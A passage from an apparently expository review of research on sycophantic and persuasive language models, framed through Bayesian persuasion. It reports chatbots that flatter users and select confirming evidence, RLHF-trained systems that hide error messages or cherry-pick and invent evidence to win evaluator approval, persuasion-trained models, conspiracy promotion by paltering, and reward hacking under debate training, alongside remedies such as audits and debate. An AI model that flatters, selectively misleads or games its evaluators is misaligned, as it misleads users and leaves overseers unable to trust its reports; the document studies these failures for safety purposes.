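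### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. A user has several hypotheses about how something works. She names one to the chatbot, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and asks for evidence. An unbiased chatbot would give her examples from the real process, and she would gradually converge on the truth if it was among her hypotheses. The sycophantic chatbot instead gives her an example that would be typical if the hypothesis she named were true, and she mistakes it for an example from the real process.

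Let $p(h)$ be her belief in hypothesis $h$ before she sees the example $d$. The probability that the chatbot produces $d$ depends on which hypothesis $h^*$ she happens to name, so it is the sum of $p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)$ over all of them. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. Her average posterior for $h$ is therefore

$$\sum_d \Big[\sum_{h^*} p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)\Big]\,\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d\mid h')\,p(h')} \;=\; \sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; p(h).$$

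The two sums cancel, so the average belief is the same after the conversation as before it. The same holds after any number of rounds. The real process doesn't appear in the calculation, so the users can't be learning about it.

This result resembles Bayes-plausibility but is stronger and more worrying. Bayes-plausibility holds only on average over the possible states. Given the true state, evidence from an honest source moves the average belief towards it. Here the average belief stays the same even given the true state, because the evidence comes from the users' own beliefs.

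Individual users become more and more confident. Suppose each of them starts by giving a 60% probability to one hypothesis and 40% to another. After enough examples, about 60% of the users will be almost certain of the first hypothesis and about 40% almost certain of the second, whichever is true. A survey of average opinion would find no effect, because the average probability given to the first hypothesis would still be about 60%.

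Chandra and colleagues' chatbot, which invents evidence, shifts the user's belief more than this one does. Suppose a user gives one side a 60% probability, and the likelihoods are Chandra and colleagues' 3/5 and 2/5. If the chatbot shows her an example drawn from the hypothesis she names, her average belief in that side stays at 60%, because even a true hypothesis sometimes produces examples that count against it. If the chatbot always makes the most pleasing report, the average rises to 61.5% in one round.

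### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a task adapted from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each participant learned that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave a new sequence, and the participant guessed again, for three guesses in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even.

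If someone guessed "numbers that increase by 2", the chatbot might answer with 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't. Both satisfy the real rule, so the chatbot could strengthen the person's belief in a wrong guess using only true examples.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
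| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm every guess. This supports the idea that an ordinary chatbot, at least in this task, behaves like the sycophant in the model. The gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was large and statistically significant, though this comparison was exploratory. In the planned comparison, confirming and contradicting sequences differed in the predicted direction, but not significantly.

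Random sequences mostly made people doubt their guesses. About 70% of that group still failed to find the rule, but their confidence had fallen, as it should when a guess is wrong. The theory doesn't explain why random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses. One possibility is that 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "increasing even numbers", whereas a random sequence can contradict both.

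More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Participants who were making no progress may have been more likely to leave, which would make random sequences look more helpful than they were. But dropout can't explain most of the gap in discovery. Even if 16.1% of the random group had also left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule. The confidence figures are less certain because the missing ratings are unknown.

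A larger limitation is that no group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better alone. It does show that an ordinary chatbot is much worse than a source of random examples. In Wason's original task, participants proposed their own sequences, and most tested only sequences that fitted their guess. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore do little more than continue a habit people already have. The chatbot experiment was also brief and had low stakes, and participants saw only two new sequences before their last guess.

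### What real conversations contain

Both models treat sycophancy only as a choice of evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot messages to 19 people whose logs showed delusional thinking and who reported, or whose families reported, that the conversations had harmed them psychologically. Because the logs contain 391,562 messages, the researchers used a language model to label them with 28 codes they had developed. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

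Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in most chatbot messages, giving the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. But they define sycophancy broadly. In 37.5% of messages the chatbot gave grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 36.3% it summarised what the user had said. Only one of the six codes for sycophancy, dismissing counter-evidence, is directly about evidence. It is therefore clear from the logs that these chatbots agreed with users very often, but not how much of that agreement worked by selecting facts.

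Many of the false beliefs were about the chatbot itself. All 19 users treated it as sentient at some point, and the chatbot implied that it was in 21.2% of its messages. A user's only evidence for this is what the chatbot says, so the case is closer to Chandra and colleagues' inventing chatbot than to their factual one, which picks one true fact from several. Both models also leave out the emotional side of these conversations. After a message in which either party expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

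Real users who suspect sycophancy may not behave like the informed user either. Chandra and colleagues mention Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery and continued to spiral even after he eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy. A lawsuit by Florida's attorney general cites an analysis of his logs that found agreement in 86% of exchanges and flattery in 91%, according to PPC Land's *always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users mit model finds*. An informed user in the simulations would have discounted what such a chatbot said. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

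The sample can't show how common such cases are, because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so the logs can't show that sycophancy was more frequent where people came to harm. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic and pushed back more on a benchmark called SpiralBench. Moore and colleagues still saw sycophancy and delusional content in their GPT-5 conversations, but they had too few to compare the two models.

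Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested whether chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. They fitted a statistical model to chat logs from 19 users. The model uses earlier messages from both sides to predict whether each message will endorse a delusion. It fitted significantly better when the chatbot's messages could affect the user's later ones. Delusional chatbot messages therefore helped to predict delusional user messages, but they may not have caused them. Nobody assigned users to different chatbots, so something else, such as a change of topic, could have produced both.

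The estimates partly match the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' model. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded within about a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

The largest accumulated influence, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Neither 2026 model includes this influence. In both, the chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so if she changes her mind, its next report will support her new view. The chatbots in the logs tended to stay with a delusion they had already endorsed, so a user who began to doubt it might have found the chatbot still arguing for it.

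## What experiments with language models show

The sycophantic chatbots in the simulations selected evidence by a rule that the researchers wrote. Commercial systems have no such rule, so if they select evidence to win approval, it is because training favoured that. The selection matters only if people respond to it roughly as the theory predicts. Experiments can test both whether language models select evidence this way and how people respond to it.

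A language model can mislead people by selecting among true facts, as the prosecutor does, but it can also state falsehoods or make more claims than anyone can weigh. Only experiments that isolate selection test the theory directly, and there are few of them.

### Training on what the evaluator can see

In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues published *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theory of RLHF for evaluators who see only part of what a system did. For example, an evaluator might see the log of a repair but not whether the program now works. She has to guess whether it does from what such logs usually mean, and she scores the repair based on that guess.

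Let $s$ be everything that happened in one task, $G(s)$ its true value to her, and $o(s)$ the part she sees. Her belief that $s'$ happened, given what she saw, is $B(s'\mid o(s))$. Her score is therefore

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)\;=\;\sum_{s'} B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

If the developer treats these scores as though she had seen everything, training raises the average score, which may differ from the average value. For any given system, let $J$ be the average value of its work and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average score. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overrates the work, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

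$$J_{\text{obs}}\;=\;J+E^+-E^-.$$

Suppose training selects the system that the evaluator scores highest on average, although another system would have done more valuable work. Compared with the better system, the selected system must lead the evaluator to overrate its work more or underrate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

For example, suppose a successful repair is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and the evaluator thinks a clean log means a 90% chance of success. One system repairs 60% of programs and shows an error message whenever it fails. Another repairs only 50% but deletes its error messages. A third repairs 60% and adds a long demonstration to each success, which makes the evaluator certain it worked but lowers the average payoff by 0.05 per task.

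| System | True value | Overrated by | Underrated by | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its errors | 0.60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Deletes its errors | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Demonstrates each success | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

Training on these scores would favour the system that deletes its errors, although its work is the least valuable. Even the time-wasting demonstrations score slightly higher than plain, honest logs.

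Deleting an error message is a form of selection, since everything left in the log is true. But the ceiling on deception doesn't protect the evaluator here, because she is naive and reads every clean log the same way, whichever system produced it. If she knew that the second system always deleted its errors, she would score its logs at 0.5, and it would lose to the honest one.

A developer could try to account for what she can't see. Lang and colleagues show that she can then sometimes work out the true values from her scores. In other cases, two different sets of values would produce the same scores, so she can't learn which is right from more feedback of the same kind.

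### What happened to approval after training

The theory describes the system with the highest possible score, but real training may stop well short of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effects of real training. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The false-approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

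On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with evidence that it had cherry-picked or made up. On the programming problems, it wrote programs that passed the tests people tried but failed others, which is close to what the prosecutor does with the shoe size. The experiment therefore mixed selection with falsehood. The increases show that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it, but not how much selection and falsehood each contributed. The people were under time pressure, however, and an evaluator with most of a day for each answer would presumably catch more errors.

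Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the model GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to agree with the user mildly or strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four got between 53% and 54% of general knowledge questions right. On another test, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6%, the mildly agreeable one 44.7% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

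Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the other three, and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. The uninstructed version's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the two agreeable versions.

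Training on ratings like these would push a model away from the objective version. It would do little to separate the uninstructed version from the strongly agreeable one, although the agreeable one gave up far more right answers under pressure. Approval can therefore fail as a safeguard even where it doesn't favour the worst system.

That inference is tentative, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The people who gave the ratings never saw a model abandon a right answer, and the policy questions had no right answers. The instructions changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people each revised emails with feedback from one version of the model, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. The experiments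 varied agreement and tone but didn't test selection of evidence, and only the separate accuracy test involved falsehood.

### Models trained to persuade other models

Two papers from 2025 build senders on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, but in both of them the receivers are also language models.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) took controversial claims from four existing collections of debates and arguments. One model, the sender, argued for a claim. Another model, the receiver, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chose one of seven stances from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender's gain was the number of steps the receiver's stance moved towards the claim.

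The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.23 steps on average with a single message and 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward that rose with the receiver's support for the claim. Training raised its gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. It also did better against two kinds of receiver that weren't used in training, so the improvement wasn't specific to one receiver model.

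This is close to pure training on approval, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. It is less clear that the gains come from Bayesian persuasion. Suppose the seven stances are evenly spaced, and the receiver picks the one nearest to her probability for the claim. If she is a well-calibrated Bayesian, the conversation can't change her probability on average, so the sender can gain only from the rounding. Rounding can shift her stance at most half a step against him before the conversation and half a step in his favor afterwards, so his average gain can't exceed one step.

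DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit against all three kinds of receiver over three rounds, gaining 1.81 steps against Mistral-7B. Even the small model, before any training, gained 1.21 steps against Mistral-7B with a single message. These receivers may have started out underrating well-supported claims, or changed their minds more readily than a Bayesian would, or their stances may not track probabilities so neatly. A large gain may reflect a gullible receiver as much as a skilful sender.

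The experiment differs from the standard model in other ways too. In training, the sender writes its message after learning the state, without being bound to a rule. The claims are also controversial, so there is no record of right answers from which to calculate a false-approval rate.

Cheng and You think two patterns in their results fit the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver already gave the claim a medium to high probability, but almost any persuader finds a firm opponent hard to move. Stronger senders also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You treat as a sign of strategic disclosure. However, they measured variation by how similar the messages were in meaning, and messages can vary without being informative. The study didn't separate the effect of selecting evidence from the effects of falsehood or volume. The 45 human participants only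 judged whether the receivers' changes of mind looked reasonable.

### Announcing one's own dishonesty

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to supply the commitment that an ordinary conversation lacks. Their sender describes its own reporting rule as part of the message. For example, a car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he will lie and call it good. A buyer who thinks good and bad cars are equally likely can then work out that a car he praises has a 1/1.8, or about 56%, chance of being good.

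One version of the sender spells out such calculations, and another makes the same case in everyday language. He and colleagues compared both with a simple persuader and with one that used emotional appeals and other rhetoric. In the main test, each sender tried to persuade model receivers in 100 scenarios, such as one about taking up vertical farming. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the sender and knew the receivers' priors and payoffs, receivers accepted 98% of offers with calculations, 83% of those in everyday language, 58% from the simple persuader, and 56% from the rhetorical one.

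But nothing forces the sender to follow the rule it announces. It could announce the prosecutor's rule and then praise every answer. A receiver who believed the announcement would approve every answer, whereas an informed one would treat the announcement as cheap talk. The method therefore works on receivers who accept the sender's account of its own honesty, a weakness the judge doesn't have.

He and colleagues also tested whether the calculations were persuasive because they were correct. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and evaluator, and replaced the correct calculations with either wrong ones or ones in the same format that were irrelevant to the decision.

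| Calculations in the message | Accepted by receivers who knew the theory | Accepted by other receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 47% |
| Wrong | 56% | 26% |

Wrong calculations made the sender much less persuasive, so the receivers did some checking. But irrelevant calculations worked almost as well as correct ones, and the differences of 5 and 8 points could easily be chance, since each figure came from 100 scenarios. He et al. conclude that the appearance of authority probably did more to persuade receivers than correct reasoning did, although they regard their estimate of its share of the effect as an upper bound. When 25 AI researchers compared the messages, they preferred those built on the theory 63% of the time. Some said that the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't fully checked them. These researchers only compared messages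 and didn't have to make decisions based on them.

Another test tripled the penalty for a bad outcome, which should raise a rational receiver's threshold for accepting. Acceptance of the version with calculations fell from 96% to 31%, but acceptance of the everyday version fell only from 58% to 50%. He and colleagues call the smaller drop robustness, but from the receiver's side it looks like a fault, because she accepts nearly as often when the offer has become much more dangerous.

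The skill was easy to pass on to a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model won acceptance for 51% of its offers with calculations at first, and for 95% after He and colleagues trained it on about 1,700 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Training only on messages that won acceptance is a crude way of training on approval, although here the larger model had written them.

### Persuading people with many claims

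The largest recent experiments with people measured the volume of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

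The AI systems moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they had helped choose the topics and done paid research. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

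The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restrictions, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

The slower AI made a third as many claims but still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about 70% of the full effect. Later claims in a long conversation therefore seem to add less than earlier ones. Slower replies may also have given people more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect on a logarithmic scale.

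Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little evidence, people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or a person may be more likely to hear the one claim that appeals to her. The last case resembles a sender who keeps trying until something works, except that the listener also sees the failed attempts. If she ignores the claims that don't appeal to her, she makes much the same mistake as someone who never saw them.

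The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

An earlier study by the same research group tested 19 models on nearly 80,000 people and found that greater persuasiveness can come with lower accuracy. One model's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to load people with information, according to *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian account of Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of true ones that help its case.

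These experiments show how much a fast source of arguments can change people's minds, but not how often it moves them away from the truth. Support for a policy has no agreed right answer, and a person who hears 37 relevant facts may have good reason to reconsider.

### Misleading people with mostly true facts

Conspiracy theories are a better test in that respect because most are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

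Those three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. In the third, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
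| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction, the chatbot promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. The instruction removed most of the effect of promotion and left debunking almost as effective as before. One would expect this if supporting facts are easier to find for true claims than for false ones, as they were for the strictly factual chatbot in the simulations.

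In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was instructed to promote a theory, it made no attempt to do so, and it often argued against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64% of the standard version's effect. By these figures, the conversations where it didn't follow the instruction explain a little under half of the drop from the standard version's effect, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

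Those 8 points come closest, in these experiments, to showing that selecting evidence works on people. The chatbot used mostly true statements to support a usually false conclusion, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. The first two experiments provide similar evidence, although the chatbot was free to lie in them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by about 11 points.

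The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of selection, because about 6% of the claims were still false, and true claims might have persuaded people even if nobody had selected them. A better experiment would take one pool of true facts, show some people a random sample and others the facts the system chose, and compare both groups' conclusions with what the whole pool supports. The rule-discovery experiment came close to this design, but used number sequences instead of arguments.

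A fourth experiment used newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82.1% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. Of these three, the model with the smallest share of false claims had the largest effect, although they differed in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

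The participants' ratings matter for any developer who trains on them. In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. Perhaps they liked hearing support for an idea they half believed. But when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments, the debunking chatbot got the better ratings, so it is hard to say whether training on such ratings would favor promoting conspiracy theories or debunking them.

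In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims reversed the damage, leaving belief 5.8 points below where it had started. This kind of correction identifies particular claims as false, so it would be harder to make if every claim had been true.

### Whether the laboratory is a fair guide

Large effects in paid experiments don't mean that AI systems change minds on the same scale elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people would normally spend 14 minutes in a text conversation with a persuader, and that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. Olson makes a similar point about the earlier study, whose participants also had to be paid. She estimates that a campaign could set up such a chatbot in a few weeks with about $50,000 of computing, but might struggle to get voters to talk to it.

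The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But AI persuasion can immediately change what people do. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

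These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will soon swing elections, but they apply much less to someone who reviews an AI system's answers. Reading its justifications is her job, so the system doesn't have to compete for her attention. It also matters little if she would change her mind in six months, because the developer will have used her verdict for training by then. She may still be harder to persuade than the people in these experiments. Most of them gave opinions on subjects they had no special reason to know about, while she can run a program the system wrote and see whether it crashes.

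## What can restore the evaluator's protection

### A stricter threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose an evaluator with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 announces that she will now approve only at a posterior of 0.9 or higher. If the sender can choose any signal and responds with his best one, her approvals fall from 60% to 33% of cases, and her correct verdicts rise from 70 to about 97 out of 100.

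She still considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she would gain by approving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The stricter rule helps only because it makes the sender choose a better signal. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) points out that once the signal is chosen, a Bayesian receiver makes the same choices whether she plans them in advance or waits for the message.

This is also why she will be tempted to relax the rule. If a message brings her posterior to 0.6, she has promised to reject, although six in ten of these answers are right. A sender who expects her to give in has no reason to offer anything better. She therefore needs something to hold her to the rule, such as a company policy that she can't waive, or enough future answers to make sticking to it worthwhile. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes a receiver who ignores the sender unless his signal gives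 her at least as much as it gives him. Her refusals leave her worse off now but can force him to reveal more later.

Sometimes she needs no such commitment. In a model by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, which *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) discusses, a company tests a drug until a regulator approves it. The regulator gets her best outcome just by waiting if the company can't pause its tests without abandoning the drug, but many outcomes are possible if it can. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied senders who can only choose which existing piece of evidence to show. As *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) explains, they found that the receiver's best rule is one she would be willing to follow even without committing to it.

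A strict threshold can also hurt the evaluator when the sender's best evidence can't meet it. Suppose his best test passes all 30 right answers and 20 of the 70 wrong ones, so a pass raises her posterior to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, she rejects everything and gets 70 verdicts right. If she lowered the threshold to 0.6, he would have to report the test in full, and she would get 80 right.

If she doesn't know how good his tests are, she can combine a minimum standard with a quota, the kind of rule that *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) arrives at. In this example, she might promise to approve the best-supported third of all answers, leaving out any with a posterior below 0.6. A sender with the weak test then gets 33 of his 50 passing answers approved, and about 77 of her verdicts are correct. A sender with a perfect test can't get more than 33 approvals whatever he does, so he neither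 gains nor loses by giving her the evidence that makes 97 of her verdicts correct. The rule therefore relies on his goodwill to provide it.

A threshold also protects her only if she calculates her posterior correctly. The naive evaluator multiplies her odds by 4 for every favourable argument, even when the sender makes ten tries per answer and hides his failures. With a threshold of 0.9, she needs three favourable arguments instead of one. This lowers the false-approval rate from 89% to 32%, but the rate rises to 79% if he makes twenty tries.

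She could avoid the calculation by committing to require a specific kind of evidence, as the receiver does in one version of the model in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020). For the caching answer, she might require a recording in which the program crashes, then stops crashing when someone switches off the caching code. This rule is easier to keep than a promise about probabilities, but she has to know in advance which evidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

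### Random checks with penalties

Now suppose that someone thoroughly checks a random share $f$ of the approved answers. An approval is worth 1 to the sender. If a check finds that the answer is wrong, he loses the approval and pays a penalty $c$. Passing off a wrong answer then earns him $(1-f)-fc$ on average, which is negative when

$$c \;>\; \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

If one in five approved answers is checked, the penalty must exceed 4. The sender then prefers rejection for any answer he knows is wrong, and his best signal reveals everything.

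Deterring a sender who isn't sure whether an answer is right takes a larger penalty. With $f = 0.2$ and $c = 5$, he loses only 0.2 on average from a wrong approval, so he would still seek approval for an answer he thought 20% likely to be right. To stop him from seeking approval for answers he thinks are less than 80% likely to be right, the penalty must be 24, so that he loses on average four times as much from a wrong approval as he gains from a right one.

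The checks also have to find the errors. If they catch only half of the wrong answers checked, the minimum penalty rises from 4 to 9. If they never catch a certain kind of error, such as a program that fails only on rare inputs, no penalty will deter the sender from submitting answers with that error. The sender also mustn't be able to predict which answers will be checked, or he can give wrong answers only when he expects no check.

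Checks take a lot of time. If the evaluator approves 30 of her 40 answers and reproducing a crash takes most of a day, checking a fifth of the approved answers takes about a week. She could check only 1% and set the penalty above 99 times the reward for approval, but this works badly in training. Out of 1,000 approved answers of which 100 are wrong, a 1% check finds one error on average and has a 37% chance of finding none. If it finds none, that round of training rewards all 100 errors. The developer must also wait for the results before training on the verdicts, and apply each penalty to the output that failed the check.

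### Giving someone a reason to disagree

The prosecutor's method fails if the defence can order tests too. The judge convicts all 60 defendants whose shoe size matches, so the defence lawyer gains from any further test that might lower the judge's belief that they are guilty. If a test leaves the probability of guilt above zero but below one half, the prosecutor gains from another test that might raise it. The tests stop only when the judge is certain, so she makes no mistakes. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that this outcome is typical when senders have exactly opposed interests.

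Opposing interests among senders can protect even a naive receiver. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker who takes all evidence at face value can still reach the right decision if the interested parties know the facts, can prove them and want different things. The party that the whole truth favours then has a reason to reveal it.

Competition between senders doesn't always protect the evaluator. A second system that also wants approval has no reason to expose the first one's errors. A defence lawyer who can't order a DNA test may be unable to undo the effect of the shoe-size evidence. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) identified the general condition, as *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) recounts. Whatever the others reveal, each sender must be able to produce alone any more informative result that the group could have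 produced together. When this condition holds, competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would; otherwise, they may reveal less, depending on what they want.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) analyses how costs affect disclosure when senders each have separate evidence. When hiding evidence is costly, a sender has less reason to hide it if a rival discloses a lot, because the receiver is likely to learn the truth anyway. When disclosure is costly, such a rival instead gives the sender a reason to stay silent and avoid the cost.

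Timing can also change how competition between senders affects disclosure. In *Collective Sampling*, Zhou (2023) finds that if evidence keeps arriving until every sender agrees to stop, having more senders, or more strongly opposed ones, leads to more disclosure. But *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (2018) models repeated competition and finds that senders reveal less as they become more patient.

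### Experiments on AI debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for a single answer, which is wrong half of the time. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models judge such questions. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting a model judge answer directly.

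More recent experiments have tested people who already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views, but about 5 points and not statistically significant among sceptics.

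In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser strongly influenced the judges. Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who began with the wrong one, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who began with the right one. Debate made switches from right to wrong less common. Among people with mainstream views, they happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

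*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger series of experiments with 507 people and newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, in turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

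This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than a reader might expect from the total of 507. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the 9-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

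Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Adding more human judges and weighting their votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When panels of identical model judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs.

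Debate relies on the true answer being easier to argue for. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for this, since models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. But if both debaters share a mistaken belief, the one assigned the right answer has the harder job. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

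Training debaters to win creates a new sender problem because it gives each debater a reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model replaces the human evaluator. Debate reduced the tendency to win reward by exploiting the judge, but the researchers still expect such training to produce exploitation by default unless the developer also restricts the debaters. They found that a debater learns to point out mistakes, or to exploit the judge's blind spots, much more easily than it learns to convince a judge of a true solution after its opponent has given a flawed one. Training with debate also took more steps than ordinary training.

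### Taking the choice of evidence away from the sender

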